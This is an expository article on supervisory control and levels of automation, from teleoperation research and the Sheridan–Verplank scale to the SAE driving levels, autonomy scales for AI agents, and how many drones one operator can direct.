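# Supervisory Control and Levels of Automation: How Many Machine Agents One Person Can Direct

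## What supervisory control is and where the idea came from

In supervisory control, a person, called the operator, intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that itself controls a task. An agent is any machine or program that carries out a task the operator has delegated. To delegate a task is to hand it over with the authority to decide, within limits, how to do it. Engineers developed the idea of supervisory control in the 1960s for machines that handle objects at a distance. By 1984, the term covered aircraft, ships and spacecraft, chemical and power plants, and robots in factories, in space and under the sea (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*). Most of the theory and experiments come from human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. AI software agents are the newest application.

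A seabed search shows how the operator's job changes. One person might steer a small submersible by joystick, watching the camera picture and correcting heading, depth and speed every few moments. If they look away, the vehicle drifts. Another person might have five submersibles, each with its own sonar and computer. This operator marks a strip of seabed for each vehicle on a chart and sets a maximum depth and a time to return. The vehicles hold their own course and steer around obstacles. The operator checks each one now and then, and spends longer on any that has stopped moving.

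Under direct, or manual, control, the person's eyes and hands are part of the mechanism that keeps the vehicle on course, so one vehicle fully occupies one person. Under supervisory control, the vehicle can stay on course without them, and the number of vehicles one person can direct depends on how long each can run alone and how much attention it needs when it cannot. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places the two kinds of control at opposite ends of a spectrum.

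### Origins in remote manipulation

The first machines of this family had no computer. In the 1940s R. C. Goertz at the Argonne laboratory in the United States built "master-slave" arms for handling radioactive material behind a protective wall. The operator moved a master arm, and a slave arm on the other side copied the movement and passed back any resistance it met. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that electrical and hydraulic links soon replaced the cables and steel tapes, and closed-circuit television let the operator sit at any distance from the work.

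Great distance brought a new difficulty, because signals take time to travel. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how this delay affects manual control. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple handling task and found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict how long it would take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem under Sheridan's supervision, ran further experiments. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, observed that most operators, without instruction, adopted a strategy he called "move-and-wait", in which they made a short movement, stopped, and waited to see the result before making the next one.

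The strategy is accurate but slow, and the cost is easy to write down. If a task takes time T₀ without delay and the operator has to stop and wait N times, then with a round-trip delay d the total is roughly

T = T₀ + N × d

In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan gave the delay d as an average of 2.6 seconds for a manipulator on the Moon and at least 188 seconds for one on Mars. In a hypothetical task with twenty waits, the delays would add a tolerable 52 seconds on the Moon but more than an hour on Mars.

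Nobody can shorten d, because the speed of light sets it, but an engineer can reduce N. If the remote machine can carry out five movements on one command, checking its progress with its own sensors, the twenty waits become four and the loss on Mars falls to about twelve and a half minutes. This was the central argument of the 1967 article. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed an arrangement between direct control, which delay makes slow, and a fully independent robot, which would have to cope with every contingency by itself. In their arrangement, a computer at the remote site controls the manipulator and makes the routine decisions. A person occasionally gives it a sequence of subgoals, adjusts its settings and makes up for its limited judgment.

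They also sketched, without measurements, how the best division of work shifts with delay. They expected direct control to be fastest with a short delay, and the advantage to move towards the machine with a longer one. Later work suggests that they underestimated the machine's advantage. At the Stanford Research Institute, Hill and Bliss compared increasingly automatic levels of control and reported an advantage for the most automatic one both with a three-second delay and with none. Sheridan notes that automation can help even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when it is about to drop an object or hit something. The MIT group was applying the idea to underwater vehicles by 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* also introduced the well-known ten-level scale of automation.

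### The comparison with human staff

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with supervising people. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the detailed results for the supervisor. How closely the supervisor has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. Sheridan and Hennessy spell out this analogy and credit it to Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 article. In the article itself, the comparison is mostly implicit in the vocabulary. Ferrell and Sheridan come closest to it when they say they want commands at least as general as those one would give "a very small child", such as "Get object a".

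Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish two senses of supervisory control, which differ in how much the computer must do. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop: it acts, senses the effect through its own instruments, and corrects itself without input from the operator. In the broader sense, the computer need only translate the operator's commands into detailed actions or condense raw data into a readable display, even if it gets no immediate feedback on what it does. The operator may be unable to tell the difference, since everything passes through the computer in both cases. But the difference greatly affects how many agents one person can direct. A machine that only translates commands will not detect that it has gone off course, so somebody has to watch it.

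In process plants, the term has a slightly different meaning. Nimmo, in *What is a supervisory system?*, describes computers of the early 1970s that could influence a plant only by changing the set points of separate electronic controllers. A set point is the target value, such as a temperature, that a controller is meant to hold. In this usage the computer supervises other controllers, whereas in the human factors literature the supervisor is a person.

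### What the supervisor does

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the operator's work as a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning.

Planning is deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. In the seabed search, the operator divides the area into strips and decides which vehicle takes which. A person's planning can also make the computer's problem far smaller, as Ferrell and Sheridan showed with a small calculation. A pair of jaws has to move block A to a new place on a flat surface without hitting a wall or a second block, B. The jaws are either open or closed, and the jaws and the two blocks can each occupy any of 10 × 10 positions. To find the best sequence of movements by brute force, a computer has to consider 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two million, possible states. If a person first splits the job into "move B out of the way" and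 "move A to its place", the computer faces two problems of 20,000 states each. A well-chosen subgoal removes most of the possibilities before the search begins, however fast the computer is.

Instructing is putting the plan into a form the computer can execute. For the seabed search, this means entering the strips, the depth limit and the return time. In the MIT laboratory, operators used a programming language called Mantran, whose basic command moved the hand in a given direction until a sensor registered contact or the hand had travelled a set distance. Operators could combine these commands into larger ones and name them. Some instructions are hard to type, though, because people rarely think consciously about small hand movements and find them hard to put into words. Ferrell and Sheridan therefore proposed mixing symbols with gestures. The operator would enter "GET" and indicate the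 object by moving a control arm.

Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues. If the pictures from one submersible are blurred, its operator might have it travel closer to the seabed and change nothing else. How much an operator monitors depends partly on trust. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), people moved a simulated block from one hole to another and could use automatic routines for parts of the job. The display went dark while a routine ran, but the operator could call it back. When the routines contained programming errors and sometimes failed, operators kept calling the display back to reassure themselves that the system was still working. An unreliable agent therefore takes up the operator's attention even while it is working properly.

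Intervening means interrupting the automatic control, either to stop one task and start another or to take over by hand in an emergency. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button. In their nuclear plant example, safeguards start automatically in an extremely abnormal event and the operators take the follow-up actions, while in less threatening failures the operators manage the whole response themselves.

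Learning means using experience to plan better. An operator who has twice had a submersible caught in the same kelp bed will route the next search around it.

These functions run at different speeds. The supervisor moves quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, takes longer to go from intervening to giving new instructions, and takes longest to apply lessons to the next plan.

Sheridan's lists vary between five functions and six. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a step between monitoring and intervening, in which the operator discovers that the machine has failed or finished its task. Sheridan's *Automation* has "diagnosing" in the same place. The longer list is arguably more useful for an operator with many agents, because watching a vehicle, realising that it is in trouble and working out why can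 each take time, and a five-part list does not list the last two separately.

### The two computers

The classic diagram of supervisory control places two computers between a person and the task. Sheridan calls the one facing the person the human-interactive computer and the one facing the task the task-interactive computer. The human-interactive computer sits with the operator. It accepts commands in a language suited to people, presents the state of the work in a readable form and may also give advice. The task-interactive computer sits with the machinery, for example in a submersible or beside a robot arm. It reads the sensors, drives the motors and closes the fast control loop.

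The human-interactive computer is separated from the task-interactive computers. The separation may be physical distance, which brings delay and a limited data rate. It may also arise because one human-interactive computer serves many task-interactive ones and has to divide its time among them.

In supervisory control, the operator and the machine exchange far less information than they would through a joystick and a live picture. Sheridan lists goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders as what the operator sends. The machine reports accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensor data only when the operator asks for it. Ferrell and Sheridan thought a bare "OK" might be enough of a report after a successful manoeuvre, but that when something goes wrong in a complex system, fixing it may take considerable communication. An operator's work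 therefore tends to come in bursts, and the quiet periods are a poor guide to how many agents that person can handle.

Ferrell and Sheridan also proposed using the computer on the operator's side to run a model of the remote machine, so that the operator could see what a command would probably do without waiting through the signal delay. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the model.

Once the task-interactive computer can run its own loop, the diagram allows one operator to supervise several such computers. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a mid-1980s text reprinted in the journal *Studi organizzativi*, describes the development of remote robots in six stages. In the first, a person works hands-on. Displays and controls then come between the person and the task, followed by computers that first assist and later close the loop themselves. In the fifth stage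 the computing splits into the two parts described above, and in the sixth one person supervises several processes, each with its own task-interactive computer. Sheridan called these systems "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", which suggests that he still expected each one to need a lot of attention.

### Span of control, situation awareness and workload

Researchers borrowed the term "span of control" from management, where it means the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. In supervisory control, it means the number of agents one operator can supervise with acceptable performance. The definition must include performance because an operator can always start more agents than they can supervise adequately.

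Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that as the span of control widens and commands pass through more levels, the system seems more complex to the operator and a wrong action is more likely to cause a loss of control, unless the subordinates can interpret general commands sensibly on the spot. They had no measurements to support this, but it is plausible that a wide span requires agents that can work out the details for themselves.

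Supervisory control also requires an operator who can manage without seeing everything. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor of a complex, partly independent system cannot be aware of all events in it at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with complete information. They also point out that activity at one level of a hierarchy tends to be hidden from the other levels. This separation is efficient in normal operation, but it makes the system's state very difficult for the supervisor to determine when something fails.

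An operator's situation awareness consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator might perceive that one submersible has slowed down, understand that a fishing net is dragging on it, and foresee that its battery will run out before it gets home. An operator may also do one of these without the others, such as seeing the falling speed on the display without knowing what it means.

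Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited capacity to attend, remember and decide. It is distinct from situation awareness, since an operator can have little to do and still lose track of what the machines are doing, or be very busy and know exactly. Automation does not lower workload in any simple way. In McCandlish's experiment, the aim was to finish the job with as few commands as possible. The automatic routines eventually reduced the number, but at first they did not, and people did worse on the part of the task that they still had to do by hand. Ferrell and Sheridan concluded that the operators were using the help to make the job easier instead of improving their score. They suggested that an operator may even choose a weaker routine over a powerful one that demands foresight, because the weaker one is less tiring to use. They therefore argued that a performance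 score can mislead unless the experimenter also knows how hard the operator was working and on which parts of the task.

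## Scales for dividing decisions between person and machine

Under supervisory control, a person and a machine can share a decision in many ways. A submersible's computer might offer the operator three routes around a wreck and wait for a choice, or it might take one and report it afterwards. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to classify these arrangements, first by listing what people and machines each do well and later by grading how much of a decision the machine takes over. The grade affects how many agents one person can direct because it determines whether an agent must wait for a person before acting.

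### The Fitts list

The American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues wrote the best-known list of what people and machines each do better in a 1951 report on air traffic control. The list was later named MABA-MABA, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces to the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In the version in Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people are better at keeping information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and making judgments. Machines are better at reacting quickly to a control signal, exerting large forces evenly and accurately, reasoning deductively, and holding information briefly and then erasing it.

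To use the list, a designer assigns each function of a system to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Some entries are out of date, since computers can now store information for decades and find the relevant part instantly. A designer who wants more than a rule of thumb also needs measurements of how well people would perform each task in the new system. Fitts's group saw that this would take a research programme. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote Price's 1985 conclusion that the data did not exist and probably never would. The list also assigns each function wholly to the person or to the machine, a limit that the next generation of researchers set out to remove.

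### The ten levels of 1978

Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to share a single decision between a person and a machine. Each is a level of automation, meaning how much of a decision or action the machine takes over, from none to all. Sheridan explains in a later book that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
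|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided; it may then carry out the decision | Makes every choice |
| 2 | Helps work out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps work out the options and suggests one | Can ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to carry it out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
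| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and carries it out unless the person stops it | Vetoes in time (approval has become veto) |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it afterwards | Reads the report (the veto has disappeared) |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it only if the person asks | Asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports it only if the computer thinks the person should know | Waits to hear |
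| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Waits to hear |

At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. The two work similarly when the operator is paying attention, but when the operator is busy elsewhere, the machine waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

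This difference becomes large with many agents. Suppose twelve submersibles each propose a change of route every ten minutes, and the operator needs one minute to judge each proposal. The operator can judge only ten of every twelve proposals. Under management by consent, vehicles start to queue and do no useful work while they wait. Under management by exception, all twelve keep moving, but at least two of every twelve changes go ahead unreviewed.

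From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say before the machine acts, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. The scale therefore measures both the machine's authority and the information the operator receives. Its numbers only rank the levels, and there is no reason to think that the step from level 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

### Four stages, each with its own level

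The ten levels mostly concern the choice of an action, but a machine can do a lot of a person's work before there is anything to choose. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, modelled on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. A designer can set a separate level for each stage. The three also reworded the ten levels, and many later authors quote their version, in which the computer at level 10 ignores the person.

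When a patient's blood pressure begins to fall on the night after an operation, a monitor with little automation at the first stage displays every signal, but the nurse has to notice the change. A more automated monitor directs the nurse's attention by sounding an alarm when the pressure crosses a limit.

The second stage is diagnosis. A computer might help modestly by plotting the blood pressure beside the pulse and the latest blood tests. It might also list possible causes, or combine everything into one conclusion, such as internal bleeding.

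The third stage is choosing a treatment, and the ten levels apply to it almost word for word. At level 2, the computer lists fluids, a drug and a second operation as options. At level 5, it proposes fluids and waits for the doctor to agree. At level 6, it announces that the fluids will start in two minutes unless the doctor objects.

The fourth stage is delivery. A nurse can regulate a drip by hand, or an infusion pump can push the fluid into the vein and control the rate itself.

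The four settings are largely independent. A hospital could have a computer make the diagnosis on its own and leave the treatment to the doctor, or have the doctor enter a diagnosis and the computer choose the treatment automatically. Both systems are partly automated, but they can fail in different ways, which a single number would not show. In the first, the doctor can still catch a wrong diagnosis before treating the patient. In the second, the computer can choose the wrong treatment for a correct diagnosis, and if the pump that delivers the drug is also automatic, nobody has a chance to catch the error before it reaches the patient.

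### Combining stages and levels into a degree of automation

Four separate settings describe a system well, but they make it harder to say whether one system is more automated than another. To compare experiments on different machines, researchers used a single ranking called the degree of automation. One system ranks above another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a higher level and a later stage.

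In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) reduced the four stages to two, assessing the situation and deciding what to do. He gave the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. When assessment has a low level of automation, the aid displays all nearby aircraft. At a high level, it displays only the one most likely to be a threat. When decision-making has a low level of automation, the aid offers possible courses of action, such as climbing or turning left. At a high level, it makes the decision and tells the pilot to climb.

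Of the four aids, the command to climb clearly has the highest degree of automation and the display of all traffic the lowest. The other two cannot be ranked against each other, because the single-threat display has a higher level at an earlier stage and the list of options has a lower level at a later stage. If we ranked them with a scoring system, the order would depend on how much weight we gave the decision stage. Suppose a low level scores 1, a high level scores 3, and we multiply the score by some weight when the aid works at the decision stage. The list of options would then rank above the single-threat display only if that weight were greater than 3.

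| Collision aid | Score if the decision stage counts double | Score if it counts fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Displays all traffic | 1 | 1 |
| Displays only the likeliest threat | 3 | 3 |
| Offers possible actions | 2 | 4 |
| Commands one action | 6 | 12 |

Both columns follow every rule in the definition, yet they put the middle two aids in opposite orders. No unit exists for comparing how much automation a step in level adds with how much a step in stage adds, so there is no way to choose between the columns. Researchers who use the degree of automation therefore make only comparisons in which the order is clear. It has still been useful, mainly for studying a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

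### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy and experiment

A year before the four-stage model appeared, Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They distinguished four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function, which gives 81 possible combinations. Endsley and Kaber named ten of them.

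| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
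| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Supervisory control" here names a single level near the top. The term's usual sense is much broader and would cover several of the rows.

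Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the experimenters made the automation fail several times to see how well people recovered. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer implemented the chosen option. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been implementing options for them. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

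Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This shared generation of options is the only difference between decision support and batch processing, so a designer who moves two levels up the table from batch processing may end up with a worse system. The experiment tested only thirty people on one task, which is a small base for general rules, but it gave designers a reason to ask which function the computer should take over and to stop expecting performance to improve steadily with each higher level.

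### Objections to levels as a design tool

Automation transforms work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. When a hospital replaces hand-regulated drips with infusion pumps, for example, the nurse has to program the pump, check the program against the prescription, and work out why an alarm is sounding. A list of functions would show only that the nurse has one job fewer. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue on such grounds that designers will make no progress by allocating functions according to "who does what", because these methods assume that a machine can replace a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They want designers to ask how to make people and automation get along together.

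Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object that levels describe a fixed division of labour, whereas people and machines that work together are interdependent even within a single function. For example, a submersible that has snagged on something can measure the pull exactly but cannot identify what is pulling. Its operator may recognise a fishing net in the picture but cannot feel which way it drags. Freeing the submersible takes both of them, and a table that assigns the task to "person" or "computer" leaves out the information they must exchange. In the group's own approach, coactive design, the designer works out for each step what each party needs to observe and predict about the other, and how each can direct the other.

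The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls these studies "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The board objected that they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also said they wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete levels and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. No single level describes a drone that automatically takes off, flies between waypoints and returns to base if it loses the radio link, but needs a person's approval for everything it does over the target.

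In a set of slides, the Defense Science Board recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It offered instead a framework in which designers explicitly allocate each cognitive function to the person or the computer, separately for each phase of the mission and each rank of command. This framework drops the single number but still has designers decide who does what, a practice Dekker and Woods reject.

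Some industries had tried levels of automation and dropped them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had given their pilots explicit levels in a rigid hierarchy. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, a display that guides their steering, independently and in different combinations. Several airlines concluded that these combinations cannot be ranked from less to more automation, the same problem as with the two middle collision aids. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group discussed the levels over five or six meetings. A speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

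The debate reached its height in 2018, when Kaber, who had helped to write the 1999 taxonomy, published a critical review of the whole approach. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms discussed in the review: designers should never use some of the levels, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question. Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that experiments had given inconsistent results, but considered levels handy and the best thing that human factors researchers had to offer designers. As a remedy, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) proposes describing how people actually respond at each level and using those descriptions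 to build more detailed frameworks for design.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear plants, doubt that detail will help. They re-examined the 18 experiments in the main statistical review of the subject and found that only four used participants other than students. Those four, together with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators, showed no consistent relation between the degree of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness. Five studies are too few to prove that no relation exists, but they are enough to make it unwise to apply results from students with a few hours' training to a control room.

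Jamieson and Skraaning also list questions from their own design work that the research on levels had not addressed. They ask whether an operator should deal with many separate automated agents or with one "meta-agent" representing them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to the agents. Anyone deciding how many agents a person can direct faces these questions before choosing a level of automation.

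Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others. The later NASA talk does both. It reduces the model to two stages, which leaves the designer with one main choice, between automation that helps people understand a situation and automation that decides for them. It also adds transparency, meaning displays that explain what the automation is doing and why, which Wickens expects to lessen the effect of a failure. This is a fair defence of the degree of automation as a rough forecast, but it does not address the objection about interdependence, because the model still describes what the machine takes over and not how the person and the machine depend on each other.

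Sheridan conceded more in a comment on Kaber's review, writing that making a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective" and that design would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. The later book adds that the scale in the 1978 report was never intended as guidance for designers. Designers received it as guidance anyway when the Federal Aviation Administration included a table of automation levels in its 2003 human factors design standard. Other researchers have kept the idea of graded authority but let the operator set the level for each task by delegating during the work.

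### The driving levels

The best-known scale is a later one, J3016, in which the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, cites it as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot go on | Where the system works |
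|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | System does one of the two, person the other | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

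The last two columns have no counterpart in the 1978 scale. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision while both are working. They do not specify who has to take over when the computer fails or the conditions under which the machine works, so a machine at level 10 could be usable only in daylight on dry roads.

The column on coping with trouble matters most for the span of control. A level 3 car needs a person who is ready to take the wheel when alerted, so in practice each car needs its own driver. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody has to be ready to drive it at a moment's notice, and one person can look after several cars from a distance. Yet the two cars could have the same number on the 1978 scale, since both steer, brake and change lanes without a person's approval.

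Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the J3016 standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the car's speed or steering. Kaber proposed a version in which level 3 gives the person more to do, particularly in navigating and monitoring the surroundings and the system. A level 4 car under J3016 drives itself only in certain conditions, but Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, reproduces a five-level version from the US road safety regulator in which level 4 is "fully autonomous".

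### Scales for AI agents

Software agents built on language models can search the web, write code and operate a computer for long periods, and their designers face the same choices about authority. Some authors apply the driving levels directly to these agents. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has levels from L0 (hard-coding a task) to L5 (full autonomy in all conditions). At L3, the agent has full autonomy in some conditions and can decide when to hand control back to a person.

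In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) named each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, and may offer suggestions | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and the results, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
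| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long stretches, and asks for advice | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs approval | Supplies what is missing, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Works without asking anything | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

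In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the "operator" is a person who does most of the work with a machine's help, almost the opposite of the operator in supervisory control. Other scales use the same words for different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI system, at level 2, and contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, at level 3, whom the agent calls on.

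Feng and colleagues describe how an agent at each of their five levels would handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at every level. At level 1 the user decides to look for reports first and data later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan and the two divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. When the agent cannot get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. At level 3 the agent does the work and asks which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. Levels 3 and 4 differ most clearly at the end, when a level 3 agent may ask what the user most wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen an informal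 document in bullet points and asks only for a yes or no. At level 5 the agent delivers the finished report without consulting the user.

The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A highly capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined.

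Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale grades a single decision, while Feng and colleagues grade the working relationship across a whole task, and a research task contains hundreds of decisions. Their levels also specify which means of control the user has, such as editing, taking over, pausing or switching off, and which side starts the conversation. They have no separate level for management by exception, in which the agent announces each important step and proceeds unless the user objects. That arrangement falls somewhere between level 4, where the agent stops and waits for approval of certain actions, and level 5, where the user can only shut everything down.

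Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its score reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, a user on standby gives it level 4 help, such as approvals, then level 3 help, and so on until it passes. Its level reflects the least user involvement it needs to pass. An outside body could then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

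The procedure does not fully match their definition. An agent designed never to consult anyone is level 5 even if it often fails, but in the test it would miss the threshold in the first round and receive a lower level or none. The test therefore partly measures capability, which it was meant to exclude. This may matter little to a regulator, since an agent that works alone and badly is a poor candidate for a level 5 certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has adopted the five roles without the test and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

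A user's role is only a rough guide to the span of control, because none of these scales, from 1978 onwards, measures how often an agent needs a person or for how long. A level 4 agent will usually be less demanding than a level 3 agent. But a level 4 agent that meets a login page every two minutes interrupts its user thirty times an hour, while a level 3 agent on a long reading task might ask for direction twice.

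## Which tasks are handed over: steering, navigation and mission decisions

How often an agent needs its operator depends largely on which tasks the operator keeps. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes these tasks as nested control loops and compares how many vehicles one person could direct as machines took over more of the loops.

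### The nested control loops

Suppose a drone has to photograph a damaged bridge. The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight, for example by levelling the wings when a gust tips them. The navigation loop brings the drone to the bridge on time through a series of waypoints on the map and keeps it away from threats and no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, here a camera. In this loop somebody looks at the pictures, decides whether they show a crack, and sends the drone round again if they are unclear.

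Alongside these three loops runs health monitoring, which means checking that the fuel, the engine, the radio link and so on are within normal limits. A person does this only now and then, and a busy operator gives it the lowest priority.

Each loop depends on the loops inside it. If the drone stalls, it leaves its route, and then it cannot photograph the bridge. An outer loop, however, can fail without stopping the inner ones. An operator who misreads a picture still has a drone that flies level and can come home. The operator therefore has to put motion control first, navigation second and the mission third.

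This order is demanding for anyone who flies by hand. Stable flight takes constant small corrections that cannot wait, so the route and the pictures have to share whatever attention is left. An operator who becomes absorbed in a picture neglects the corrections that keep the aircraft in the air. Cummings and colleagues link "numerous Predator crashes" to violations of this order. The Predator, an American military drone, had a crew of two at the time.

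When one person flies two drones by hand, controlling each drone's motion takes priority over other tasks, and both drones need the same pair of hands. Designers of recent interfaces accept this limit. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display that shows a fleet of drones above a miniature model of the site. The operator can fly any drone by hand, but only one at a time. The others continue on their own, and they resolve route conflicts, return home or hold position if something goes wrong.

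Cummings and colleagues proposed that when one operator directs many vehicles, each vehicle should run its own motion and navigation loops, while a single mission manager serves them all and the operator deals mainly with that manager. In 2007 they thought automation generally could not do the reasoning in the mission loop, because that reasoning takes judgment and experience. Machines have since taken over part of it. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator types a sentence asking the drones to check some houses for fire, and an AI model that interprets images picks out the camera frames that seem to show a fire.

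### Nine studies compared

Cummings and colleagues examined whether automating more loops lets one person direct more vehicles. They collected earlier experiments, took from each the largest number of vehicles that an operator controlled effectively, and estimated how automated each loop had been. For these estimates they used a shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which merges levels 4 and 5 into management by consent and levels 7 to 10 into a single level at which the machine decides and acts alone.

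In the table, "by hand" means the computer gave no help with the decisions in that loop, and "automatic" means the person had no part in them.

| What the operator supervised | Motion | Navigation | Mission | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no further aids | Automatic | By hand | By hand | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot for the route | Automatic | Consent | By hand | 2 |
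| Small drones with automatic alerts | Automatic | By hand | Consent | 2 |
| Drones in a comparison of consent and exception | Automatic | Consent to exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones with computer-proposed plans | Automatic | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Automatic | Consent | Choice of options to consent | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Automatic | Automatic | Consent to exception | 8 |
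| Air traffic | Automatic | Exception | Does not apply | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

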